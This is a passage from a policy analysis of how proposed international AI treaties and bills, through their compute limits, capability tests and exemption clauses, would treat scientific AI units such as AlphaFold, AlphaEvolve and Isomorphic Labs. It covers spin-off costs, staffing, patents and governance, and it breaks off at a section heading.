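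A 1% cut in training time is small. The kernel seems to have accounted for only about 5% of Gemini's training time, so even a large improvement to it could not have saved much more. The saving in engineers' time may matter more in the long run. AlphaEvolve cut the work of optimising a kernel from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. A faster-trained Gemini can also become a better source of proposals for AlphaEvolve, though the published figures don't show how strong this feedback loop is.

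Separating AlphaEvolve's scientific uses from AI development would be difficult, because the same software does both. Users set its task by supplying an evaluator, which might score kernels for AI development or mathematical constructions. The owner therefore could not simply delete the part that improves AI. If a government allowed AlphaEvolve for science only, it would have to check which problems people gave it.

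Many of the scientific results also come from improving other AI models. In genomics, AlphaEvolve improved DeepConsensus, a Google model that corrects DNA sequencing errors, and cut errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. On a power grid problem, it raised the share of cases in which a neural network found a workable solution from 14% to over 88%. Schrödinger, a chemistry software company, used it to train and run its models of molecular forces about four times as fast. Outside science, the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Both companies used AlphaEvolve as Google Cloud customers, so a project that took it over would have to decide whether to keep serving them.

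### What is public about Isomorphic's engine

Isomorphic Labs' IsoDDE combines simulation models, which make the binding predictions and probably need no language model, with agents that probably do need one. In November 2026 the company described a suite of "foundational simulation AI models" together with agents that "navigate and reason over highly complex biological systems."

Isomorphic has not named the model behind the agents. "Proprietary" could mean that it trained its own language model or that it wrote its own software around a model from Google or another lab. It more likely built on an existing model, since training a competitive general-purpose model is expensive and Isomorphic's business is developing drugs. Gemini would be the obvious choice for an Alphabet company, but there is no public confirmation that Isomorphic uses it.

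Isomorphic has disclosed equally little about its computing supply. In November, when turmoil at the chip maker Nvidia was worrying some AI companies, Hassabis told Bloomberg that Isomorphic has "very secure compute pipelines", as Dina reports. He did not name a supplier. If most of the chips belong to Google, a project that took over Google's data centres could cut off Isomorphic's supply without taking over Isomorphic itself. A long contract with an unrelated cloud provider would be safer, and Britain's offer of access to its supercomputers might meet part of the company's need.

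If Isomorphic lost its agents, it could probably still design drugs, but more slowly. It was already working for Eli Lilly and Novartis in early 2024, when such agents were far less capable. The simulation models would still make predictions, but chemists would have to do more of the reading and choosing themselves.

Isomorphic's leadership has become easier to separate from Google DeepMind's. *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) announced in August that Hassabis would hand over the daily running of Google DeepMind and keep leading Isomorphic. Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs Google DeepMind, including Gemini's development. Hassabis remains its chair and has become Alphabet's chief scientist, so he still has ties to both organizations.

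The six checks give these results for the three products:

| Check | AlphaFold 3 | AlphaEvolve | IsoDDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Its own; available to academics | None of its own; uses Gemini's | Its own simulation models; the agents' model is undisclosed |
| Code | Public for running the model | Private, but open-source alternatives exist | Private |
| Computing power | One data-centre chip to run it; many more to train it | From seconds to about 100 compute-hours per candidate, plus Gemini | Supplier undisclosed |
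| Data | Mostly public | Each user supplies a problem and an evaluator | Includes data from drug companies |
| Staff | Mostly moved to other work | A team at Google DeepMind | Isomorphic's own employees |
| General-purpose model | Not needed | Essential; a weaker one would give weaker results | Probably needed for the agents only |

### The break-up of the AlphaFold team

AlphaFold easily passes every check except the one on staff. In late July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had broken up the team behind it. The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic* reported that most of the original AlphaFold authors had moved to other work inside the company over the previous year. Some went to projects built around Gemini, others went to enzyme design, nuclear fusion or genomics, and a further group joined Isomorphic. Nearly a quarter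 of the authors who had worked full-time at Google DeepMind had left the company entirely.

Kohli told the Financial Times that for nine years Google DeepMind had focused on grand challenges, with a concrete goal for every project. "The strategy has evolved," he said. The lab is now also building Gemini-powered systems to assist scientists and eventually automate parts of their work, while competing with OpenAI and Anthropic on AI agents.

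The best-known researcher to leave was John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Hassabis for AlphaFold. Earlier in 2026 he and a colleague, Jonas Adler, had joined Code Strike, an internal group Google set up to improve its AI's programming ability. In June Jumper announced that he was moving to Anthropic after nearly nine years at Google DeepMind (Constantin, 2026, *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic*). Adler and Alexander Pritzel, another AlphaFold researcher, are also moving to Anthropic.

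Google DeepMind confirmed the internal moves but disputed that the change was sudden. A spokesperson told Scientific American that many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier. The company also said that many AlphaFold researchers still work across Google, Google DeepMind and Isomorphic, according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind disbands its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold team*. Both accounts can be true, since "most" of the authors may have moved within the past year and "many" before it. Either way, the team no longer exists as a unit that a project could absorb or a buyer could acquire.

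Outside scientists were not very worried about the AlphaFold team's break-up. John Moult, who co-founded the competition that showed how well AlphaFold worked, told Scientific American that it would not seriously affect the usefulness of the work, because other people are now doing it too. Debora Marks, a computational biologist at Harvard Medical School, said "I'd do exactly the same." Moult did say that some problems remain unsolved, such as predicting how a protein switches between shapes. AlphaFold's public database and prediction server are still running, so the science has continued without the team, at least for a model that others could copy.

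Jumper's career also shows how hard it would be to sort employees into science staff and general-purpose staff. He moved from protein structures to AI programming without leaving Google. An international project that wanted the best machine-learning researchers would have good reason to recruit from the science units, and exempting those units would leave some of these researchers outside the project. Researchers might also leave the labs without joining the project. Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior engineers, and his colleague Sanjay Ghemawat are starting an independent company to speed up discoveries in machine learning, science and engineering. The company will still have ties to a large AI developer, because Google is a founding investor and will provide cloud services.

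### Can general-purpose models replace the specialised ones?

If general-purpose models could do everything that AlphaFold and similar models do, a science unit that kept only its specialised models would soon be obsolete. The best recent test comes from protein design. In November, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) that its general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Laboratory tests of proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs found evidence of binding across five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026), which summarises a report in Nature.

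The 11% rate is useful because a laboratory that tests 100 designs needs only a few to work. In 2024, Google DeepMind's specialised protein designer, AlphaProteo, succeeded on seven of eight targets, and between 9% and 88% of its designs bound, depending on the target. The comparison is rough because some targets are much easier than others, but it doesn't suggest that GPT-6.2 has overtaken specialised models. Specialised models also helped to supply the protein sequences and choose which candidates to test, so GPT-6.2 alone might have done worse.

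General-purpose models are taking over the work of operating specialised models faster than they are replacing the models themselves. SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, tested an OpenAI model in mid-2026 with its biological content filters switched off. It reported in *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that the model excelled at reproducing published biological AI tools and at carrying out protein-design workflows. Until recently, trained computational biologists did this work. A unit that lost access to such models would need to hire more people, but its own specialised models would still run.

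Specialised models may also remain useful for checking what general-purpose models propose, as the evaluator does in AlphaEvolve. GPT can propose thousands of proteins, but finding out which ones work takes slow and expensive laboratory tests. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) gives this dependence on laboratories as the reason AI has made slower gains in biology than in mathematics or physics. A model like AlphaFold can screen candidates in minutes, leaving far fewer to test. Better general-purpose models could therefore increase the demand for good specialised ones, at least until the general-purpose models can predict as accurately themselves.

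Some models fall between specialised and general-purpose. OpenAI made GPT-4b micro by taking a small version of GPT-4o and training it further, mostly on protein data, for work with the biotechnology company Retro Biosciences. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* reports that larger versions trained on more data did predictably better on protein tests, much as language models do. GPT-4b micro has a specialised use, but its weights derive from a general-purpose model, so a project that claimed all of OpenAI's general-purpose weights could reasonably object to a spin-off taking it.

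For now, a biology unit could leave with its own models and do good work for several years, though its disadvantage would grow as Gemini and GPT improved. The disadvantage would be greatest for units working on mathematics and software, where a computer can check the answers and a general-purpose model needs the least specialised help.

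## Which units would the proposed rules exempt?

A science unit able to work without its parent company could still train models only if the law allowed it. None of the published drafts names Isomorphic, AlphaFold or any other unit. They regulate training runs and, in some cases, what a model can do, so a unit's work would be exempt only where it stayed within those rules or received a special exception. Two teams at Google DeepMind could therefore be treated differently.

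The compute limits in the drafts range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Some protein models already exceed the lowest limit, but the best-known scientific models are far below the highest.

### Limits at 10²⁴ FLOP

In the MAGIC proposal, Hausenloy and colleagues write that narrow systems "would remain unaffected", but they suggest in a footnote a low limit of 10²⁴ FLOP for any training run outside the project. They do not explain what would happen to a narrow model above that limit, though their reasons for using compute suggest that the ban would apply. They favor compute because it can measure every type of AI, and they list diffusion models among the types a cap would affect. AlphaFold 3, which turns a random cloud of atoms into a structure step by step, is a diffusion model.

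Another footnote in the proposal suggests two limits. Developers above the lower one would face audits and reporting in their own country, and training above the higher one would be "prohibited by default." That phrase leaves room for exceptions, but the proposal has no procedure for granting them.

The draft treaty that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, does have a procedure. If Anyone Builds It's *Article IV* sets these rules:

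| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report before starting; the treaty's agency can monitor, pause or refuse the run |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban, unless the treaty's executive council grants an exemption |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Ban, with the same possibility of an exemption |

A report must include all the training code and an estimate of the compute. If the agency does not reply within 30 days, the developer may go ahead, but the agency can extend the period as often as it likes. AlphaFold 3 took about 20 days to train, so the wait could last longer than the training.

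The agency's inspectors would also get supervised access to the training data, and the agency could refuse to allow a training run if it thought that access was insufficient. This would be awkward for Isomorphic, whose partners supply confidential data for particular projects. The draft requires protection against copying and disclosure, but Merck or Johnson & Johnson might still want a say before inspectors looked at their results.

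Article II of *If Anyone Builds It* defines a training run as any computation that optimises an AI's parameters, with no exception for models that work in only one field. Under the same article, the parties would assume that anyone who developed AI above the limits without permission was trying to create superintelligence. This would include a protein laboratory that went slightly over the limits, even if its model could only do biology.

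The exemption clause would let the executive council, by a two-thirds vote, permit activities "such as safety evaluations, self‑driving vehicles, medical technology" if the agency's director-general considered them safe. The council could allow runs above 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, or instruct the agency to presume approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Medical units have the best claim to an exemption because the clause names their field. Weather, fusion and materials research would have to qualify as "other activities".

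A two-thirds majority may be hard to reach. In the related agreement by Scher and colleagues, the council starts with only two members, the United States and China. If the same voting rule applied there, both would have to agree, so either government could block an exemption for the other's medical researchers or trade its vote for something unrelated.

Scher and colleagues chose a limit that catches some harmless work because nobody knows how much training compute produces dangerous abilities, and they consider a limit that is too high far worse than one that is too low. They also point out that capable general-purpose models already exist just above 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4×10²⁴, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5×10²⁴. If the council raised the limit tenfold for everyone to allow more biology work, it would also allow new chatbots of that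 size. The treaty needs an exemption clause because compute alone can't distinguish biology work from chatbots.

### Forethought's limit at 10²⁷ FLOP

In Forethought's draft treaty, member countries could train a model above 10²⁷ FLOP only with the project's approval and with oversight to confirm that the model was not gaining the ability to "meaningfully automate AI R&D". A protein or weather model would pass that check easily, though anyone is unlikely to train one that large. The project could change the limit later. In a summary of the plan elsewhere in the same note, members would ban all frontier training runs outside the project, with no mention of approval, so labs would prefer the treaty text.

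The monopoly in Forethought's companion note is narrower, covering only large training runs that aim at AI R&D automation or catastrophic technologies. Under one version, companies would ask the project for permission for each large run, and the project would grant it to trusted labs that accept oversight. Under the other, companies could train what they liked, but a large model that meaningfully improved AI R&D automation would be illegal. Forethought considers the second version less restrictive but riskier.

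Under either version, supervision would apply to a handful of companies. Forethought suggests testing a model's abilities at regular intervals during training, or placing the project's supervisors inside the company. Most science units would be exempt from this supervision because their models are too small.

### Tests of what a model can do

Some proposals also classify systems directly by their abilities. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. AlphaFold would score high on intelligence within its one task, but low on autonomy and generality. Aguirre would encourage such systems as "Tool AI" and expects them to transform medicine and speed up scientific discovery.

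Under this plan, developers of systems that combine all three properties would face strict liability, meaning they would pay for harm even if they had been careful. Developers of more limited systems would have a safe harbour from that rule. But Aguirre also wants hard caps on the compute used to train and run AI, so a very large model might be restricted even if its purpose is narrow.

AlphaEvolve is harder to classify. A person sets each task, which limits its autonomy, but it can work on any problem whose solutions a computer can score. Regulators could reasonably call it either a tool or a fairly general system.

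The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, directs the United States to seek international agreements banning superintelligence, though it would not create an international project. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence partly by whether a system matches or exceeds people "across a broad range of domains or tasks," or could easily be modified to do so. AlphaFold predicts protein structures far better than any person, but it would be exempt because it works in only one domain.

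A second test in the bill would cover more of the systems used for science. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical commentary that quotes the bill, reports that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six "precursor" characteristics. The first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by only 1%, which is not a great acceleration, but it does automate kernel optimisation, and that alone might be enough to ban it.

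The list also includes the capacity to deceive people and to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A prosecutor might argue that some protein-design models can uplift weapons design. If so, Isomorphic's investors could break the law along with its scientists, because the proposal bans funding such models as well as developing them. The sponsors' summary mentions prison terms of up to 20 years and a "corporate death penalty", and Reason points out that the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations.

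Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and he was enthusiastic about medical breakthroughs. The bill would pause development of "advanced AI" until a new federal department had written rules, but the sponsors' summary does not define that term and contains no exemption for medicine or science. In November Casar called for a "skinny bill" against AI that builds better AI. Such a law would not affect AlphaFold or ESM3, and the main science tool at risk would be AlphaEvolve.

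### Five models against the limits

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, estimates that training took about 3×10²¹ FLOP for AlphaFold 2, released in 2020, and about 4×10²² FLOP for AlphaFold 3. It bases such estimates on the number of chips a developer used, their speed, and how long they ran. EvolutionaryScale reported using 1.07×10²⁴ FLOP to train the largest version of ESM3.

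Labs rarely publish the training compute of their newest general-purpose models. The table uses gpt-oss-120B as a smaller example and xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, as a larger one. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | *If Anyone Builds It* treaty | MAGIC's suggested limit (10²⁴) | Forethought's limit (10²⁷) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 3×10²¹ | No report needed | Below | Below |
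| AlphaFold 3 | 4×10²² | Report needed | Below | Below |
| ESM3 (largest version) | 1.07×10²⁴ | Ban without an exemption | 7% above | Below, by a factor of about 900 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5×10²⁴ | Ban without an exemption | Above | Below |
| Grok 4 | 5×10²⁶ | Ban without an exemption | Above | Half the limit |

The rules would apply to new training runs, so Biohub could keep using ESM3. It could also train the model further, but the treaty would count that as post-training and cap it at 10²³ FLOP, about a tenth of the compute used to train the original. Biohub could legally train a similar model from scratch if it used slightly less data. A model ten times larger would need the council's vote.

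Evo 2, a 2025 DNA model from the non-profit Arc Institute and its partners, also exceeds the limit. It has 40 billion weights, and its developers trained it on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. Training such a model takes roughly six operations per weight for each letter, which gives about 2.2×10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice the limit of 10²⁴. Neither the Arc Institute nor Biohub is an AI lab, so the limit could stop biologists who had nothing to do with the race that the treaty aims to end.

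Most of Google DeepMind's own scientific models are smaller. AlphaGenome, for example, trained in four hours. Even a thousand chips of the type that trained AlphaFold 2 would perform fewer than 2×10²¹ operations in that time, which is well inside the treaty's free zone.

The limits would probably fall over time. Scher and colleagues expect better algorithms and data to make models of a given size more capable each year, and Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the limit in response. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance had been halving about every eight months. If regulators cut a 10²⁴ limit at that rate, it would reach the amount of compute used to train AlphaFold 3 in about three years. A science unit that relied on being small would eventually need an exemption, and would do better to negotiate one at the start.

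Forethought's limit has the opposite problem. It would exempt every model in the table, including Grok 4, although training runs at the leading labs have grown quickly and the largest may have passed 10²⁷ FLOP during 2026. Science units could easily stay under a limit this high, but it would also give everyone else a great deal of room.

### What an exemption is worth without Gemini

An exemption would let a unit keep its own models, but it would not give the unit a general-purpose model. This would matter less under the halt agreement, because everyone could keep using existing AI. Google's scientists could run AlphaEvolve with the Gemini they already had, and no project would be building a better model for their competitors. Under MAGIC or Intelsat for AGI, the project would eventually have much better models than anyone outside it, and the exempt unit would have to buy access to them.

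Forethought's draft offers "cheap restricted API access" to countries in good standing, meaning those that follow the rules without joining. An API lets customers send requests to a model and get answers back while the supplier keeps the weights. Customers could use only the models that the project had made available. Deployment is one of the major decisions that need a two-thirds majority, so a unit might wait a long time for a new model while governments argued.

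The restrictions on the service could matter more than its low price. The project would have good reason to block requests about dangerous biology, and its filters would probably also block some ordinary drug research. SecureBio found that an OpenAI model excelled at protein-design workflows, but that test was run with OpenAI's biological filters off. An exempt biology unit might get a weaker service than the test suggests, unless it could negotiate special access.

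AlphaEvolve would face a different restriction. A project that wanted to prevent the automation of AI R&D elsewhere could hardly let customers use its best model to write faster training code. But some of AlphaEvolve's best scientific results, in genomics and power grids, came from improving neural networks, so genomics researchers might lose part of their access while mathematicians kept theirs.

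Drug companies would also worry that each request to the model could show the supplier, a possible competitor, which disease or molecule they were working on. Isomorphic would be sending its questions to MAGIC, which would share its own scientific breakthroughs, possibly including cures, with all its members. Isomorphic would also need to know who owned any drug it designed with the project's help. Forethought's draft gives the project the rights to its own work and models but does not cover customers' discoveries.

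A unit's location could also matter. Forethought lists the ability to buy frontier chips as a benefit of membership that countries in good standing do not get. Isomorphic's London and Massachusetts offices would be in founding countries, but its Lausanne office would not, so Switzerland would have to join before staff there could be sure of buying new chips. The MAGIC proposal mentions a "compute bank" that would let outsiders use the project's computing power remotely while the project monitored what they did. That would help a unit that had lost access to Google's data centres, but it would also make the unit more dependent on the project.

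An exemption would preserve almost all of a unit built around AlphaFold 3. Isomorphic would keep its simulation models but would want a contract for access to a general-purpose model, with a fixed term, confidentiality, and notice before any withdrawal of access. An exemption would do little for AlphaEvolve without such a contract.

### The 1946 plan for atomic energy

Governments once considered dividing a whole technology in this way. The *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) is better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report. Dean Acheson, the American under secretary of state, chaired the committee that commissioned it. Five consultants wrote it, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and their chairman, David Lilienthal, who ran a large federal power company.

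The consultants proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would do all the dangerous work itself. It would control uranium mines, run the plants that made bomb material, and research explosives. Nations and private bodies could do safe work under licence, such as using radioactive isotopes in medicine and research, and running small research reactors.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report counted an activity as dangerous if it solved one of the main problems of making an atomic bomb, either as it stood or after subtle changes. It judged that inspectors could not control dangerous activities if nations kept running them, because the same plant could serve peaceful or military purposes and nobody could inspect a government's intentions. If only an international authority could run such plants, any national plant would be a violation, whatever its owner claimed it was for. A compute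 limit has the same advantage, because inspectors would only need to show that a training run was too large, not what the developer meant to do with the model.

The line between safe and dangerous was less secure than the report suggested. The report classed some power reactors as safe on the grounds that operators could "denature" the fuel by mixing in other isotopes that would make it unsuitable for bombs. Within weeks, a group of scientists advising the government cautioned that denaturing alone could not remove the danger. In 1962 the United States successfully tested a bomb made with reactor-grade plutonium. A government that exempted an AI model on the grounds that nobody could turn it into something dangerous would be taking the same kind of technical risk.

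Medical isotopes show how an exempt field can depend on a controlled one. Hospitals could use isotopes safely, but most of the supply came from reactors. In August 1946, a reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which the United States had built for its bomb programme, provided carbon-14 to a cancer hospital in St. Louis. The government did not ship isotopes abroad until the following year. In 1949 Lewis Strauss, a member of the American Atomic Energy Commission, publicly opposed sending a small amount of radioactive iron to Norway because a military research institute would use it. Although the isotopes were legal and useful, foreign scientists had to wait for an American decision. Exempt science units would similarly have to wait for the project's decisions if they needed its models.

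This precedent shows how a careful group drew the line, but the plan was never tried. Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946, but the Soviet Union opposed it and the authority was never created. AI would also be harder to divide, because an employee can copy a trained model onto a disk, while making bomb material takes mines and large factories.

### Reasons to exempt science units

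Some people who want the strictest rules still support the medical case for exemption. Casar, Aguirre and the MIRI researchers all want useful AI to continue in some form. But a ban on large new biology models would do less damage than a ban on medical AI, because researchers could keep the models they have. They would lose whatever the next generation of models would have added, which nobody can measure yet. Isomorphic, for example, has not yet given a drug to a patient.

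Forethought emphasises that companies would have less reason to fight the plan if they could still profit from advanced research. Other countries would also get many of the benefits of AI without building a rival project. This is a good argument for exempting everything except the most dangerous capabilities, as Forethought proposes, but a weaker one for exempting only science. Alphabet and Microsoft have specialised science teams to protect, and Alphabet also owns shares in Isomorphic. OpenAI and Anthropic do most of their science with the general-purpose models that the project would take over, so they would gain little from a science exemption and would probably still oppose the plan.

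Exemptions could also make a treaty easier to enforce. If a treaty bans protein models, its inspectors have to watch university laboratories and medical charities as well as AI companies, and more people have a reason to evade it. Exempt units could also employ some of the researchers the treaty put out of work. The notes to the *If Anyone Builds It* treaty mention a precedent, the International Science and Technology Center, which grew out of a 1991 American programme to secure Soviet weapons. The centre paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research, partly to keep them from selling their skills elsewhere.

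### Objections and replies

A reader of Forethought's companion note asked where the line is for AI that can meaningfully do AI R&D. Forethought replied that financial fraud is illegal even though no law lists every way to commit it. Companies would have little reason to test the boundary if they could lose the right to train models, or their managers could go to prison, while permitted AI remained profitable.

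The comparison with fraud is imperfect because courts have had centuries to work out what fraud is, and they usually act after the harm is done, which may be too late for a system that can rapidly improve its successors. Vague rules can also deter honest people. A scientist who improves a neural network for reading DNA is in some sense doing AI research, and might give up a useful project for fear of being prosecuted for recklessness. Advance rulings would help. Staff at American financial regulators already issue "no-action letters", which tell a company that they would not recommend enforcement action against a particular plan. An AI agency could do the same for a science unit before it started a training run.

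Forethought worries that outsiders could turn a permitted model into a forbidden one. This risk is much greater for some models than others. ESM3 was trained on proteins and can do almost nothing with human language or software, so turning it into an AI researcher would take nearly as much work as building one from scratch. GPT-4b micro, OpenAI's protein model, began as a small version of GPT-4o, so someone with its weights could try to restore its general abilities. AlphaEvolve needs no further training, because a user can switch it from mathematics to AI development by changing the evaluator.

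The rules could exempt models that developers trained from scratch on scientific data, at least as far as AI R&D is concerned. Models adapted from general-purpose ones could stay on their owners' servers, where the agency could check how people used them. The treaty's cap of 10²³ FLOP on further training would provide some protection, though a developer can change a model's behaviour with far less compute.

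Companies might also use exempt units to hide AI talent and computing power. John Jumper moved from AlphaFold to AI programming without leaving Google, and a company could use the same freedom to move its best AI researchers into a biology team and have them continue their old work. Under If Anyone Builds It's *Article IX*, the proposed agency could interview researchers who used to do restricted work, keep track of where they live and who employs them, and place permanent auditors in high-risk organisations, including former AI research organisations. The notes cite an estimate by David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, that fewer than 150 people could be trusted with the computing budget for a frontier model. Keeping track of 150 people is feasible, but the article also covers researchers in "adjacent areas", who are far more numerous, and many biologists would dislike working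 under an auditor who reported to an international council.

Hidden computing power is easier to control, at least under the MIRI drafts. They prohibit anyone from keeping more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips in one place outside a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at 40% of their top speed, the chips would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a small unmonitored laboratory could not secretly train a large model in a useful time. The cluster that trained AlphaFold 2 was about half this size, and a unit could build another without being inspected. AlphaFold 3's cluster was equivalent to about 80 H100s, so a team repeating that work at the same speed would have to use a monitored facility, even if the training run itself were exempt.

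Forethought's plan has no comparable limit on small computing clusters, and an exempt unit could use nearly 50 times GPT-4's training compute on a single model without permission. To detect hidden work, the project would have to inspect clusters well below its 10²⁷ limit, which would take away much of the freedom that the high limit gives science units.

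## Could a science unit survive on its own?

An exempt unit would keep its parent company's funding and models. A spin-off would have to replace that funding, as well as the chips, lawyers and offices that a large company provides to its scientists at no charge.

Isomorphic's early history shows how long a separation can take even when everyone wants it. After AlphaFold 2 appeared in 2020, Hassabis and Colin Murdoch, DeepMind's chief business officer, gathered a group of employees to look for uses, according to NBC Philadelphia's *Inside Isomorphic Labs, the secretive AI life sciences startup*. Several months later they pitched a business plan to Alphabet, which agreed to fund it. Isomorphic received its first money in November 2021. In early 2022 it had just over a dozen people in a temporary London office, and it announced its first drug partnerships in January 2024, almost three years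 after its incorporation. If a treaty banned the parent's main business, a unit might have only months to separate.

### The steps of a separation

The parties would first have to list what the unit would take with it. Isomorphic is a company, so a buyer of its shares would get everything it owns, but the list would still be complicated. Its president, Max Jaderberg, said in Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI* that the company has several versions of its design engine, including some for work with partners, and that they draw on different data. A partner's contract might restrict the version containing that partner's results. For a Google DeepMind team, the parties would have to draw up the whole list from scratch.

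Patents and code come next, because the unit can't safely sell anything until it knows what it may use. Scientists from both Isomorphic and Google DeepMind developed AlphaFold 3, according to Isomorphic's website. If two companies own a patent together without agreeing other terms, their rights depend on the country. In the United States, each co-owner can normally license the patent to others without asking, while in Britain each can use the invention but needs the other's consent to license it. A clearer arrangement would give one side the patents and the other a permanent licence for a stated field, such as drug design. The licence would have to bind later owners, since an international project that absorbed Google DeepMind would become Isomorphic's licensor.

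The unit would then need computing power while it looked for a permanent supplier. Discovery Loop, the company that Jeff Dean left Google to start, gets its first year of cloud computing from Google, according to *Four Top Google Scientists Are Leaving to Start Their Own AI Company* (Small, 2026). The founders still had to replace Google's internal software. Dean writes in *Our Seed Round* (2026) that within days of the launch they had organised their work around their own file system, version control and cluster job scheduler. Few science units could do this so quickly. Dean and his co-founder Sanjay Ghemawat had designed much of Google's original infrastructure. A protein team would probably need a year or more of help from its parent. If the project had taken over the parent's data centres, the project would have to provide that help.

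Staff can refuse to move to a spun-off science unit. When a British business changes hands, its employees normally move to the new owner on their existing terms, but any of them can object, which ends their employment. Some of the DeepMind employees who had worked on the Isomorphic plan did not stay with the new company, and Hassabis and Murdoch had to hire a team from scratch, starting with the senior executives. Researchers now have even more choice. Besides John Jumper, Google lost Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, to OpenAI in the months before August 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). A parent that wanted its spin-off to succeed would also have to waive any non-compete clauses. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that some of Google DeepMind's British staff had clauses lasting up to a year.

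### Hassabis's posts on both sides

The last step is to decide who governs the new company. Isomorphic has an unusual problem here because Hassabis is also Google DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. In April 2026, when he was still running Google DeepMind, he described Isomorphic as a "second workday" that began at around 10pm, according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots* (2026). In August he told staff that he would be "leaning into my role at Isomorphic", according to Pichai and Hassabis.

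Hassabis's roles at both Google DeepMind and Isomorphic do little harm while Alphabet controls both companies. If Isomorphic became independent, Alphabet would want a high price for Gemini, chips and patent licences, Isomorphic would want a low one, and Hassabis would have duties to both. If an international project then hired Google DeepMind, he might also learn about secret models that could help Isomorphic.

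Hassabis could resign from either Google DeepMind or Isomorphic. That would be the cleanest solution, but Isomorphic might lose its founder, since he says he has worked towards AGI his whole life and might prefer to stay at Google DeepMind. Alternatively, he could disclose his interests to both boards and take no part in contracts between the two companies. Boards often handle commercial conflicts this way. This arrangement would be less effective at protecting the project's secrets, because he would still know them while working at Isomorphic. The project would probably have to deny him access to its models or make him choose between the companies.

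British law requires directors to declare such conflicts, but the company register does not list Hassabis as a director of Isomorphic, so the separation agreement should explicitly require him to declare them. An independent Isomorphic would also need to change its board to include directors who could bargain against Alphabet. Endole's listing, which seems to predate the 2026 funding rounds, shows only two directors and Alphabet as the sole registered controller.

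Google DeepMind's science teams have a similar tie. Their leader, Pushmeet Kohli, is now also chief scientist of Google Cloud, which would probably rent chips to any spin-off.

### What computing and staff would cost

Training a scientific model with 10²⁴ FLOP, the lowest limit in the draft treaties, would cost $1.4 million to $2.1 million if Nvidia H100 chips rent for $2 to $3 an hour each. An H100 running at 40% of its top speed performs about 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so the run would take 2.5 billion chip-seconds, or about 690,000 chip-hours. A thousand chips would finish it in 29 days.

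Nvidia's newer B200 is a little more than twice as fast, at about 9×10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so it needs about 310,000 chip-hours. It also costs more to rent. At an assumed $4 to $6 an hour, the bill would be $1.2 million to $1.9 million, so the newer chip saves more time than money. Rents vary with supply and contract length, and the costs below would rise or fall in proportion.

| Size of training run | H100 at $2–3 an hour | B200 at $4–6 an hour |
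|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 (4×10²² FLOP) | $56,000–83,000 | $49,000–74,000 |
| ESM3 (1.07×10²⁴) | $1.5–2.2 million | $1.3–2.0 million |
| Evo 2 (2.2×10²⁴) | $3.1–4.6 million | $2.7–4.1 million |
| Forethought's limit (10²⁷) | $1.4–2.1 billion | $1.2–1.9 billion |

Each figure covers a single successful run. Developers also pay for experiments and failed attempts, and Epoch AI has estimated that these took up most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. If experiments cost four times as much as the final run, a 10²⁴ model would cost $6 million to $10 million in total.

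Staff would cost a science unit more than a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. Isomorphic spent £20 million (about $25 million) on staff in 2023, when it had 71 employees, according to Sifted. That is about £280,000 per employee, and the total would pay for more than ten such runs. The company's loss for the year, which also reflects computing, laboratory work and overheads, was £60 million (about $75 million).

Developing drugs costs far more. Taking one drug from the laboratory to approval sometimes costs more than $2 billion over 10 to 15 years, including hundreds of millions for clinical trials, according to NBC Philadelphia. A spin-off that only built models could run on tens of millions of dollars a year, but if Isomorphic took 20 of its own drugs into trials at $300 million each, it would spend $6 billion, most of what it has raised. Hassabis told Bloomberg that he wants a platform "to do hundreds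 of drugs a year", as Dina reports, although no regulator has yet approved a drug designed by AI.

### Why one company joined a non-profit and the other raised billions

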